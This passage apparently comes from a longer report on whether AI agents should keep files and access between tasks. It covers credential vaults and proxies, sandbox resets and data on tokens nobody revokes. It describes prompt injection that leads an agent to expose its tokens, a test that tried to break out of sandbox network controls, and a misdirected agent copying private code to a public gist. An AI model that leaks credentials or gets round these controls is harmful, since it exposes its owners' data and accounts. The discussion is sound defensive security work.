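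Many people have accepted terms of this sort. More than 10 million in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million. He also said that connecting email and calendars is among the popular uses. Muse also makes purchases through Plaid, a service that links apps to bank accounts.

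OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that the company wanted to learn how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The December release extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

These numbers show that people want agents that can act in their accounts. They are much weaker evidence about whether people want that access to be permanent, because permanent access is part of the product and Muse is free for most users. A better test would be how often dot owners choose "Always allow" when they could approve a single action instead.

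### Which of these arguments need lasting access

The arguments for persistence respond to different pressures, and several of them don't require an agent to keep any access after its task.

| Argument | Main pressure | What has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding packages is wasteful | Efficiency and re-provisioning cost | Files |
| Teams build outside storage and plan files | Task continuity | Files and notes |
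| Time limits cut off long jobs | Task continuity | The machine and its access, until the job ends |
| An agent can watch and repair a live app | Task continuity | A view of the logs and a way to make changes |
| Onboarding takes weeks | Task continuity, then re-provisioning cost if the job recurs | An identity and its access, until the job ends |
| Personal agents have ongoing duties | Convenience and task continuity | Logins and permissions |

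Only the live app and the personal agent need access with no end date, and even there, the part that watches can have different permissions from the part that acts. The company with the web shop could have an ordinary monitoring program read the logs and, when an error appears, start an agent with a new short-lived credential. ChatGPT has a roughly similar feature. OpenAI's page on connected apps describes tasks that start when something happens in an app and pause if an action needs approval. However, the app stays connected throughout, so the agent keeps its access even though it doesn't have to run all day.

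A personal agent has to keep at least read access. The dot that looks for a higher internet bill must see new email as it arrives, although it could ask before changing anything, as it does in OpenAI's example of requesting a refund for a television. Read access to a mailbox alone might let an attacker who could direct the agent get into many of its owner's other accounts, because websites often let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent by email.

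## The case for keeping the work and taking back the access

Files, notes and a stable identity can all outlast a task without including a password. A team can therefore take a middle position, saving the agent's work and letting it keep its name, but storing its access credentials separately so they can be revoked without touching the rest. The company with the web shop would keep the invoice agent's notes, its log and perhaps its disk. The key to the invoice logs would never have been on that disk, so the company could revoke it without rebuilding anything.

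Anthropic has built roughly this in Managed Agents, a service that runs long jobs for other companies and opened as a public beta in April 2026. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains the design and what went wrong with an earlier one.

### Why Anthropic split its agents into parts

In Anthropic's first version, a single container held everything for a job: the files, the record of what had happened, and the harness around the model. This was easy to build, but when a container failed, the whole session was lost. Anthropic realized that its containers had become what engineers call "pets", servers that need individual care, rather than "cattle", which can be easily replaced.

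The container was also hard to debug. A bug in the harness, a lost network message and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To find out which had occurred, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held a customer's data, which more or less ruled out debugging. The harness was also written as if everything it needed would be in the same container, so customers who wanted an agent to work on their private networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

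Anthropic therefore separated three parts, so that one can fail without taking the others with it:

- The session is a log of everything that has happened in the job. The harness only ever adds to the end of it.
- The harness calls Claude and passes its requests to the right tool.
- The sandbox is a container where the agent runs code and edits files.

For the invoice bug, the parts would work together like this:

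1. The company starts a session and sends the bug report, which goes into the log.
2. The harness reads the log and calls Claude, which asks to run the shop's tests.
3. The harness passes that request to a sandbox, starting one if necessary, and gets some text back.
4. The harness adds the result to the log and calls Claude again.

If the sandbox fails, the harness gives Claude an error message, as it would for any failed tool. If Claude tries again, the harness can have a new sandbox built from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last entry. Claude also responds sooner, because it can start before any sandbox exists.

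The log preserves a job's history but not necessarily its files, since a new sandbox built from the recipe would lack any edits that existed only in the old one. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service saves a copy of the container when a session goes idle. An agent that pauses can therefore recover its files too, though a crash during a long run might still lose some. Mackey complained that teams with disposable sandboxes end up building storage outside them. Anthropic built such storage deliberately, so its agents can lose their sandbox and still resume the job.

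### Keeping tokens out of the sandbox

The single container was also a security problem. Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker who got the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

Anthropic decided that the sandbox should have no way to reach the tokens at all. It judged the obvious remedy, using tokens that allow very little, insufficient because this assumes that Claude can't do much harm with a narrow token, and that assumption gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic had already seen one assumption about its models become outdated when it added context resets for one model and found that a later one didn't need them.

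Customers now store their credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude uses an outside tool, the request goes to a credential proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault, calls the service and returns the answer, so neither the harness nor the sandbox ever has the credential.

Command-line programs expect to find a key on the machine where they run, so they get a placeholder, similar to the one in Claude Code's cloud sessions. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the proxy swaps in the real key only if the request is going to a domain the customer has allowed.

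For code repositories, *Scaling Managed Agents* describes using the repository's token to download the code and then adding it to the sandbox's connection to GitHub, so that the agent can push changes without handling the token. This leaves it slightly unclear whether code in the sandbox could read the token, since Git can store tokens in an ordinary settings file. By June, Anthropic was describing repository tokens as stored in a separate vault too, which would prevent code in the sandbox from reading them.

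An outside test supports the main claim. In spring 2026, Pluto Security ran agents on the service and tried to get around its network controls from inside the sandbox, but every attempt failed. Pluto concluded that even an attacker with full control of Claude's reasoning couldn't steal a secret from the vault. However, the agent could read any token that a developer had put in its instructions, an ordinary environment variable or an attached file.

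In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar vault sold by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in the sandbox made a successful request to GitHub, but a search of its environment, 12 likely file locations and the request itself found no token. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed none either. The vault passed all 16 security checks. This was a small test by the seller, but the successful GitHub request shows that the sandbox wasn't simply offline. The agent couldn't use another service because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked.

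Other companies have adopted the same design. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, describes it for Google's Gemini agents, and OpenAI offers vaults and placeholders for its own. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a practical benefit in a healthcare deployment, where an audit had found credentials scattered through login scripts, configuration files that any user could read, and workspace files. After the team moved them into a proxy beside each agent, the agent's container no longer held any credentials. This also helps with clawback, because a team can't delete copies it doesn't know about.

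### Cloudflare's rules for each request

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, sells sandboxes with a more flexible proxy, which its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares with older methods. Putting a token inside the sandbox is simple, but the customer has to trust the agent not to leak it and has to keep replacing it. A workload identity token is safer. It proves which program is running, and the program exchanges it for a very short-lived access token. The customer can cancel it when the agent's job is done, but many services don't accept such tokens.

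Cloudflare's proxy passes every web request from the sandbox through a short program that the customer writes. The program can log the request, block it or add a secret to it. It can also identify which sandbox sent the request, so two agents that contact the same service can use different keys.

These rules can depend on what a request does as well as where it goes. The web shop's company could let the invoice agent read from the log service and refuse everything else, even if the service only issued keys with full access. The rules can also change during a job. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a sandbox can reach GitHub and a package library while it installs software, then loses all web access. A new rule applies even to connections that are already open, so the company could cut the agent off from the invoice logs as soon as a developer merged the fix and leave its disk unchanged.

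The drawback is that customers have to write the rules correctly. Cloudflare's published code for that example uses variables it never defines, so it would presumably fail if copied as is.

Cloudflare's sandboxes sleep when idle and wake on request, and in April 2026 the company announced snapshots of their disks. A proxy adds the key outside the sandbox, so restoring an old snapshot doesn't bring back an old credential.

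### A lasting identity with short-lived permissions

An agent like the one in South's onboarding example needs more than saved work, because other systems have to recognize it for weeks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, recommends combining a stable identity record with authority that is narrow and soon expires. The record includes the agent's owner, its permitted tools, its memory stores and whether it may create other agents. It gives no access by itself. When the agent proposes an action, the system issues a permission only after checking the action against the task.

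*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives this identity four possible states, so that a company can revoke an agent's access without deleting the record of what it did. For the invoice agent, they might work like this:

| State | Situation |
|---|---|
| Registered | The company has recorded the agent and its owner but hasn't given it a task |
| Active | The agent is fixing the tax bug and can obtain permissions |
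| Suspended | The fix is finished, and the agent keeps its record and notes but can't obtain permissions |
| Retired | The company has stopped using the agent and keeps the record for audits |

The review lists eight events that should trigger revocation. The company's own software can usually detect four of them: the task is complete, or someone cancels the workflow, removes a tool, or changes the prompt or the model. The other four are a poisoned memory, a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of requests and a detected prompt injection. These can trigger revocation only if somebody notices them, and an attacker will try to prevent that. Task completion is therefore the most useful trigger, since every successful task reaches it whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

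Expiry doesn't replace these triggers because, as the review points out, a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. Asking people to approve everything again would solve the second problem but could lead to the reflexive approvals that South warns about. The review also recommends a fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later be able to read email.

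This proposal is based on other people's work. According to the review, other designs may suit some organizations better, and the proposal still lacks a widely used standard that would let a service interpret a permission covering only "the tax bug".

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat program Slack, follows the pattern to some extent. According to Anthropic's *agent identity*, Claude has its own service accounts in shared channels, so other systems log its actions under those accounts. Each thread gets its own sandbox, and a proxy attaches the credentials. An administrator decides what Claude can reach from each channel.

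Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* objects that these service accounts are still standing privilege because they remain valid between tasks. That objection is right, since storing a permanent key in a vault doesn't make it expire. Curity, which sells identity software, also says that access ends only when somebody revokes the whole identity. This seems too strong, because an administrator can remove a single connection.

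Anthropic's *Connect an authorization server* describes another option, which avoids storing a permanent key. The customer runs a server that issues access tokens. Claude's proxy presents an identity token that expires after 10 minutes, and the server decides whether to exchange it for an access token. This answers part of Curity's objection, but Claude can get another token whenever someone in the channel gives it work, so the lasting permission is now a rule on the customer's server. The identity token names the organization and the agent, and the server would need another way to check whether a task was under way.

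### Misuse without theft

An agent behind a proxy can still do harm with a credential it never sees. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have that authority. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), a proxy adds a GitHub token only to requests for GitHub's own programming interface. A misdirected agent can still use that interface to copy private code into a public gist, a page for sharing snippets, even though the token goes only where it is supposed to go.

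Kenney and colleagues scored several risks out of 25 before and after adding a vault. The scores are their own judgments, but the differences between them are plausible. The score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, and the score for connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. Kenney and colleagues conclude that a vault is "necessary rather than sufficient".

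Narrow tokens therefore still matter. Anthropic was right that narrowing a token doesn't make it safe to leave in the sandbox, but a proxy relies on the same assumption about what the model can do with its permissions. Soon after the launch, the security blogger hi120ki noted in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that the vault can't narrow a token. The customer has to set the limits when creating the token, such as whether a Slack token can write messages as well as read them. Customers can, however, block individual tools or require a person to approve each use.

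The proxy does limit how long an attacker can benefit from the token. An attacker who steals a 90-day token from a sandbox can use it from any computer until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the token is behind a proxy, the attacker has to keep acting through the agent. When a 20-minute task ends and somebody closes the session, the attacker loses access, even though the token remains valid for weeks.

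People can also misuse a vault. hi120ki found that anyone with access to a workspace's programming interface could start a session with a colleague's stored credentials. For example, Bob could attach Alice's vault and have an agent read her documents in Notion, a note-taking service, with her permissions. Anthropic's console warned about this. A former employee who still has the workspace's key might therefore be able to use everyone's stored credentials.

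### One place to cut access

With a vault, the company doesn't have to search disks and snapshots for copies of a key. It can also stop one agent from using a token without cancelling the token for everyone else. A program could remove the agent's access automatically after every task, but it would have to detect when the task was over. That is hard because, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session that finishes its work goes idle instead of ending, and an idle session may still have work in progress.

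Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the service regularly rechecks stored credentials, so deleting one takes effect in running sessions without a restart. The table shows what each way of ending the work would do.

| What someone does | What ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent finish | The current work | An idle session, its log and its access |
| Archives the session | New instructions to that session | The log, vault and memory |
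| Deletes the session | The log, sandbox and files the agent produced | The vault and memory |
| Deletes a stored credential | The proxy's use of it | The session, and the token at the service that issued it |
| Revokes the token at that service | New use of the token | The session, and perhaps other tokens obtained with it |

With OpenAI's vaults, by contrast, replacing a key doesn't change the one already set up for an existing sandbox, and deleting the key doesn't stop a running session. Customers have to end the session themselves and revoke the token with the service that issued it. A team that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI and kept the same cleanup program could wrongly think it had cut off an agent's access.

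Even at Anthropic, an agent's access is controlled in at least two places. According to Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the customer supplies a repository's token when creating the session, separately from any vault. The repository stays attached until the session is archived or deleted, so if someone resumes an idle agent a month later, it can still push code if the token still works. To prevent this, the customer has to archive or delete the session, or revoke the token at GitHub.

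Some tokens can also get past the proxy. Many services exchange a key for a temporary token, and Anthropic warns that if a program in the sandbox makes that exchange, the new token arrives there in readable form. Deleting the original key from the vault may not cancel the new token. If the program prints the token, it would presumably also end up in the session log, which records every tool result, so the saved work can include a credential. Anthropic keeps the log until someone deletes the session, and a resumed agent reads from it. In Claude Tag, Anthropic keeps the transcripts of archived sessions, and turning the product off doesn't delete them.

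Cutting access also doesn't stop everything the agent has already started, such as a job waiting in another system's queue.

Storing every credential in one place makes it a more attractive target for attackers. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and apps, detected unauthorized access to secrets its customers had stored and advised those affected to replace them. An attacker who gets into a vault might find the keys of every agent a company runs, including agents that finished their work months ago.

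A credential vault controls only the credentials people store in it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes shadow agents, which employees set up with shared keys or their own logins and never register. The company can't revoke these agents' access because it doesn't know they exist. The review recommends making the approved way to get credentials easier than the unapproved one.

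## What it costs to start clean

A company that keeps an agent's credentials in a vault can revoke them without touching the workspace. The decision to rebuild the workspace as well then depends mostly on the time and resources it takes. Whether Mackey is right that rebuilding is wasteful depends on how slow it is, which several groups have now measured.

### Where the time goes

To start an agent from nothing, a server has to boot a machine, download its image (the packaged operating system and programs), fetch the code, install whatever else the project needs, start services such as a database, and obtain credentials.

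The most detailed timings come from LinkedIn. *Firepool* (Goyal, Jha and colleagues, 2026) timed 88 starts on servers with graphics processors (GPUs), which the company uses for coding agents and for training models. With the image already on the server, the median start took 22.1 seconds. Without it, average starts took between 1.3 and 7.5 minutes, mostly because of the download. In a smaller test in *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container with three popular Python packages was ready after 17.4 seconds. For some other steps, the only figures are rough ones, such as those on the engineering blog tianpan.co.

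| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Boot a small virtual machine | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | tianpan.co |
| Download and unpack three Python packages | 15.0 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Deliver and unpack a few megabytes of code | 0.4 seconds | Goyal and colleagues |
| Install a JavaScript project's packages | 40 seconds | tianpan.co |
| Restart an agent program and reload its indexes | About 6 seconds | *DeltaBox* |
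| Fetch credentials automatically | 5.0 seconds | Goyal and colleagues |

These measurements come from different machines, so their total wouldn't be meaningful. They do show that booting the machine is a very small part of the wait, and that moving and installing files takes most of it.

Suppliers' advertised start-up times can mislead. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of machine. Its authors work for Daytona, which sells one of the four types, but the results do little to promote it. For a trivial command, the slowest type took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the job included copying a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the gap shrank to about 1.9 times. Over a run of 150 commands, the slowest type took 19 seconds longer than the fastest. That difference would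 hardly matter to a web shop, but a laboratory that trains a model on a million such runs would need another 5,316 hours of machine time.

Some projects are much slower to set up. In the forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent complained that preparing an app took at least 13 minutes, five to ten of which went on building a file that a code-checking program needs. A change of a few lines took 15 minutes in total. This is one complaint, and OpenAI may have improved its caching since, but someone with that project would have good reason to keep the machine.

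*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure for ordinary coding tasks. In 144 runs, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, even though the images were already on the machine. Podman, the program that ran the containers, spent most of that startup time changing the recorded ownership of files in images that averaged 3.5 GB. All the runs used a single computer, and a different container setup could presumably avoid much of the delay, so this is not strong evidence against starting clean.

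Averages also obscure the delays caused by failures. *RollArt* (2025), which studied agents in training, found that starting environments normally took 15% of the time spent running the agents. When environments timed out, resetting them took 78% of that time, and the average time rose to 513 seconds.

### One reset per task or one per command

The time a clean start takes matters less when the task is longer. The tasks that Zheng and colleagues ran had a median length of about eight minutes, so a 17-second start would add roughly 4% to a task of that length.

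Goyal and colleagues report a much larger penalty for a different rule, which gives every call a new machine. In one test, four agents sharing two GPUs made a series of calls that each ran for at most 1.6 seconds. The series took about 26 minutes under this rule, 13 times as long as the roughly 2 minutes it took when the agents could reuse their machines. A team that resets after each episode would avoid this penalty, because the agent keeps the same machine for all the calls in an episode. The advantage of reuse also shrinks as calls get longer. In a related test without GPUs, it fell below 10% once each call lasted more than about 100 seconds.

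Starting with a clean workspace lengthens a typical coding task by seconds, or a few percent, which is probably worth it for a known starting state. Keeping the same machine between tasks is easier to justify for projects with a long setup and for agents that do many tiny jobs.

### Preparing the machine in advance

A warm pool is a set of machines that a company starts before anyone needs them. The payments company Stripe describes one in *Minions*. Stripe copies its large repositories onto each machine, fills the caches and starts background services in advance, so a developer or agent can get a fresh machine within about 10 seconds. At LinkedIn, prepared machines handled 94.7% of 3,206 requests during a busy 14-hour period.

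The pool does the work of building a machine earlier but doesn't reduce it, and the company also pays for machines that sit idle. The machines have to suit the job, too. According to tianpan.co, a generic machine saves a fifth of a second of boot time but none of the 40 seconds spent installing packages. Graviet and colleagues suggest keeping machines at several stages of readiness, some with only the basic programs running and others with a particular repository and its packages already in place.

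Stripe's pool provides new machines, but LinkedIn's also reuses old ones. Between jobs, a program on the machine stops everything the last job started, checks that it has stopped, and empties the working folders. This takes 9.3 milliseconds if the job left nothing difficult to clean up, but took 1.67 seconds in the worst case that Goyal and colleagues built. The cleanup is not a full reset, because packages the job installed stay until LinkedIn retires the machine. To limit the risk, LinkedIn gives a used machine only to the user who had it last. Even then, the first job of that user's next session may run on the old machine before LinkedIn replaces it.

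A dependency cache shortens setup by letting a machine copy packages from nearby instead of downloading them again. A machine can also start before its whole image has arrived and fetch the missing parts on demand. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), this cut setup from 2.66 to 1.57 seconds across 100 images, although programs then read files more slowly the first time. Neither shortcut requires keeping what an agent did. A team should still stop agents from writing to a shared cache, because one agent could leave an altered package there for the next.

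Snapshots can save even more time. Sivaraman and colleagues loaded each of their three packages separately. Each took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds to load from files prepared for fast loading, and 0.29 to 0.42 seconds from a snapshot that already had the package in memory.

It is hard to know in advance which packages a snapshot should include. In 30.8% of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent requested new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. A snapshot containing every package would load slowly, so Readie keeps several small ones and, for each script, uses the one with the shortest expected start-up time. It runs each script in a new container and destroys the container afterwards. This cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with other methods using the same storage.

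Prepared copies go out of date as the code changes. Modal, a sandbox supplier, describes in *Running background agents in production* how its customer Ramp keeps these copies current for its own coding agent. Every 30 minutes, a scheduled job copies the repositories, installs their packages and makes new snapshots. The agent never has to work on code much more than 30 minutes out of date, so keeping an old machine would save it little.

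Building such a system takes a lot of engineering. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* reports that the part that starts, recovers and removes machines took "over three quarters of dedicated engineering", which presumably means more than nine months. Cognition sells coding agents and has an interest in making this sound hard, but the claim is plausible for a system that manages thousands of machines. A small company would more likely use a supplier's system. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, Anthropic makes and replaces the snapshots automatically if the customer's setup script finishes within about five minutes.

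### Starting a machine only when the agent needs one

In the first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic created a container for every session before Claude could respond, so even sessions that never ran code had to wait while the system copied the repository and started its programs. The redesign removed that wait for sessions that don't need a container right away.

Anthropic measured the effect on time to first token, which is how long a session waits for Claude to start responding. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. The larger drop among slow sessions suggests that container setup had caused most of the longest waits.

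Anthropic didn't publish these times in seconds or say whether whole tasks finished sooner. A session that needs a container still has to wait for it, only later. But a session that just answers a question no longer starts a container, so it responds sooner and leaves no container to clean up.

### A clean copy or the last used one

An operator can reset a machine by restoring a copy saved just after setup. Resuming the machine the agent last used doesn't reset it, because whatever the agent, or an attacker directing it, left there is still present.

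Speed is no longer a good reason to resume a used machine. *DeltaBox* measured a restore time of 424.7 milliseconds for E2B's system running on the researchers' own server, and an average of 1.86 milliseconds for its own system. Both systems restore whatever state someone saved, whether clean or used. E2B advises customers that its clean option, a template built from a fixed recipe, is faster than a snapshot, which is a copy of a live machine. When E2B builds a template, it restarts the operating system before saving, which removes leftover setup programs and packs the memory more tightly. A live machine's memory is more scattered, so E2B can't load it as efficiently.

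Resuming a machine does preserve the agent's place in its work. *DeltaBox* also tested a method that copied the files back, restarted the agent and repeated its earlier actions. This took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on the repeated actions. Resuming would spare an agent halfway through a job that repetition, but an agent starting a different job has no earlier actions to repeat.

Platforms mostly choose between the two based on whether the user opens a new session or continues an old one. TanStack's *Lifecycle & Snapshots* and Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots*, two tools for developers who run their own agents, show this particularly clearly. The second is for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

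| Product | A new session starts from | An old session continues from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code cloud sessions | A copy of the disk made after setup | The earlier session, without repeating setup |
| OpenAI's hosted sandboxes | A new workspace built from saved settings | The same files, while the sandbox exists |
| E2B | A template or a snapshot, as the customer chooses | The paused machine |
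| TanStack | A full build | The running machine or, failing that, the latest snapshot |
| Agent Sandbox | A prepared machine from a pool | The latest saved files and memory |

A new session usually starts clean, but developers don't have to open one. If a developer enters the next bug in the old conversation, perhaps because the agent has already read the code, the agent keeps everything left over from the first bug. The platform cannot detect that one task has ended and another has begun.

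Cleanup programs also tend to keep used machines. According to tianpan.co, most sandboxes are never shut down properly because users close the browser tab or the signal that the agent has finished gets lost. An agent waiting for a model's response also looks idle, so a program that deletes idle machines will sometimes destroy hours of work. The blog recommends suspending idle machines first, since waking one that was suspended by mistake takes only milliseconds. This is sensible, but it leaves the used machine in place. E2B's setup for OpenAI's agents similarly pauses the machine after a failed session so that the developer can inspect it.

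Customers who run OpenAI's agents on their own machines face the same problem. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns that it isn't safe to shut a machine down just because a signal shows the session is idle, since new work can start right after the signal arrives. If the customer's software can't coordinate the shutdown with incoming work, OpenAI advises leaving the machine running. Deleting the session doesn't stop the machine. Everything stays on it unless the customer writes additional software to reset it.

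### Secrets in a clean copy

A copy made before any agent has run can still contain a secret if the setup needed one. Suppose the web shop's setup script logs in to a private package library and leaves the token in a settings file. Every session started from Anthropic's cached copy would then have the token. When that copy expired, the script would run again and write the token into the next copy.

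Anthropic tells customers not to put credentials in a cloud environment's variables or setup script, because anyone who uses the environment can read them. It offers no separate store for secrets there. OpenAI also tells customers not to embed keys in images. Developers can ignore both instructions. TanStack keeps a copy made after setup indefinitely, along with any key that setup left in it, unless the developer sets an age limit.

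Another problem, according to tianpan.co, is that copies that include a machine's memory duplicate data that should be unique, such as the starting values for random numbers and the state of encrypted connections. Two machines restored from the same copy might then generate the same supposedly random key. Suppliers can fix this by giving each machine new random values after a restore, but a team that builds its own snapshot system has to remember to do it.

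A company can avoid most of these problems by saving the copy before adding any credentials, or by using a credential proxy. It then has to supply access separately at each start. LinkedIn's five seconds suggest that this takes little time if software does it.

### How often a team would choose to reset

Huici argues in *The Ten-Millisecond Agent* that teams leave machines running because they are slow to start. If a machine takes seconds to boot, shutting it down between bursts of work is impractical. Huici runs Unikraft, which sells machines that it says start in about 10 milliseconds, though he calls that a ballpark figure for minimal machines. The argument is reasonable, but those machines also resume with their old state in about 10 milliseconds, so a product like this makes it easier to switch a machine off without necessarily resetting it.

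A simple model shows how much cheaper resets might help. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the risk in it. Suppose each reset costs *c* dollars, and that leftovers make an agent steadily riskier. Just after a reset the expected loss is zero, and it then rises by *a* dollars per hour for each hour that passes. If the company resets every *T* hours, the expected loss over one interval is *aT*²/2, the area of a triangle with base *T* and height *aT*. Dividing by *T* and adding the cost of the resets gives:

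*average cost per hour = c/T + aT/2*

Waiting longer reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at:

*T = √(2c/a)*

A developer who costs $60 an hour and waits 30 seconds for a new machine loses $0.50 of working time, so let *c* be $0.50. Let *a* be $0.01 per hour squared, which means that ten hours after a reset the company is losing an expected 10 cents an hour. The best interval is then √(2 × 0.50/0.01) = 10 hours. If a snapshot cuts the wait to 0.3 seconds, the cost falls a hundredfold, but the best interval falls only tenfold, to 1 hour, because it depends on the square root of the cost.

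However, the people who decide when to reset often don't bear the whole loss. If the invoice agent leaks customer records, much of the harm falls on customers and other parts of the company, whereas each reset takes 30 seconds of the developers' own time. A team that bears only 1% of the loss will act as if *a* were $0.0001 and wait ten times too long between resets.

| Cost of a reset | Share of the loss the team bears | Interval it chooses | Total cost per hour to everyone |
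|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | All | 10 hours | $0.10 |
| $0.50 | 1% | 100 hours | About $0.51 |
| $0.005 | All | 1 hour | $0.01 |
| $0.005 | 1% | 10 hours | About $0.05 |

Cheaper resets cut the total cost to a tenth, even for the team that bears little of the loss. But that team still waits ten times too long to reset, which keeps the total cost at about five times what it could be. Faster machines can't change these ratios, which depend only on the team's share of the loss. To change them, the company would have to make the team bear more of the loss or let someone else decide when to reset.

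The assumption that risk starts at zero and rises steadily fits files and notes better than access, because a leftover key is about as dangerous in the first hour after a task as in the hundredth. For a key, it makes more sense to compare the cost of replacing it with the expected loss from leaving it active until the agent needs it again. Suppose the expected loss from a leftover key is 1 cent an hour. If software can fetch a new key in five seconds, the wait costs about 8 cents of a developer's time, so revoking the old key is worthwhile if the agent won't need it for more than about eight hours. If someone has to spend ten minutes creating and installing a new key by hand, that time costs $10, and revoking is worthwhile only if the agent won't need the key for more than about six weeks.

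## Whether teams revoke access when work ends

Many real credentials still work after going unused for far longer than six weeks. Most of the evidence covers software credentials in general, and only some of it is specific to AI agents. But agents generally use the same tokens and service accounts as other software, so the evidence is a reasonable guide to what happens to their access.

### Counts of credentials that still work

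BlueFlag Security, which sells tools for managing developers' access, examined access tokens for organizations' code repositories. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *99% of repository access tokens never expire* that 99% of the tokens had no expiry date and 84% allowed their holder to change code. Organizations had not revoked the 47% of tokens that had gone unused for more than 90 days.

BlueFlag's 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks about which credentials people choose, because permanent tokens accumulate while short-lived ones expire within hours. Suppose a company issues 1,000 one-hour tokens and one permanent token every day. After a year, it has 365 permanent tokens and about 42 short-lived ones at any moment (1,000 ÷ 24, by Little's law). About 90% of its live tokens will never expire, even though 99.9% of the tokens it issued lasted an hour. BlueFlag's figure could therefore come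 from a fairly small number of careless choices. The company still wouldn't be much safer, because an attacker can use any live token.

The 47% figure is more direct evidence of whether teams revoke access. Some tokens that sit idle for 90 days still have a purpose, such as a yearly audit, but such uses are unlikely to explain nearly half of the tokens.

BlueFlag also found that in six out of ten organizations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository. It found shadow agents, which nobody had approved, in 83% of organizations.

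Another measurement comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked credentials, and it scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens that people have left there. It also goes back to credentials that worked when it first found them and checks whether they still do. In January 2026, 64% of those from 2022 still worked. GitGuardian gives higher figures for later years:

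| Year of the leak | Still working when retested |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who revoke a leaked credential seem to do it early. By the retest, 23% of the 2025 credentials had stopped working, although many had been public for only a few months. After that, the share that still works falls slowly. According to GitGuardian, nearly 70% of the 2022 group still worked in January 2025, so only about one in twelve of those stopped working over the following year. At that rate, half of the rest would still work nearly eight years from now. If the same pattern holds for agents, a team that doesn't revoke a key soon after the task probably never will.

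Leaked credentials differ from leftover ones, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. Owners have a much stronger reason to revoke a leaked key, and they often get a warning. GitGuardian emailed 2.5 million automatic warnings in 2025. If owners leave even these keys active, they are unlikely to be more careful with one that hasn't leaked. However, public GitHub has many hobby projects and abandoned experiments, and a company with a security team might revoke keys more reliably than their owners do.

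GitGuardian's closest figure on agents covers configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when found. Some popular setup guides show users how to put a key directly in the file. Users who follow them have another copy of the key to remember when the work ends.

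Researchers with no product to sell found a similar reluctance to revoke. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including cloud and payment companies. They emailed the owners, suggested removing and revoking the credentials, and checked daily for two weeks. The number of credentials visible on the sites fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. (The starting totals differ, probably because three services blocked some of the checks.) After nearly six months, 660 still worked, 56% of the original 1,175.

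Many owners had evidently removed the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. A team can easily make the same mistake with an agent, because destroying the sandbox feels like cleaning up even if the key stored in it still works.

Revocation also varied a lot between services. Owners revoked 55% of the credentials for Amazon's cloud service within the two weeks, but only one credential each for Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. A single revocation rate for "teams" therefore leaves out large differences in what the credentials open and how easily their owners can replace them.

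### What security staff say they do

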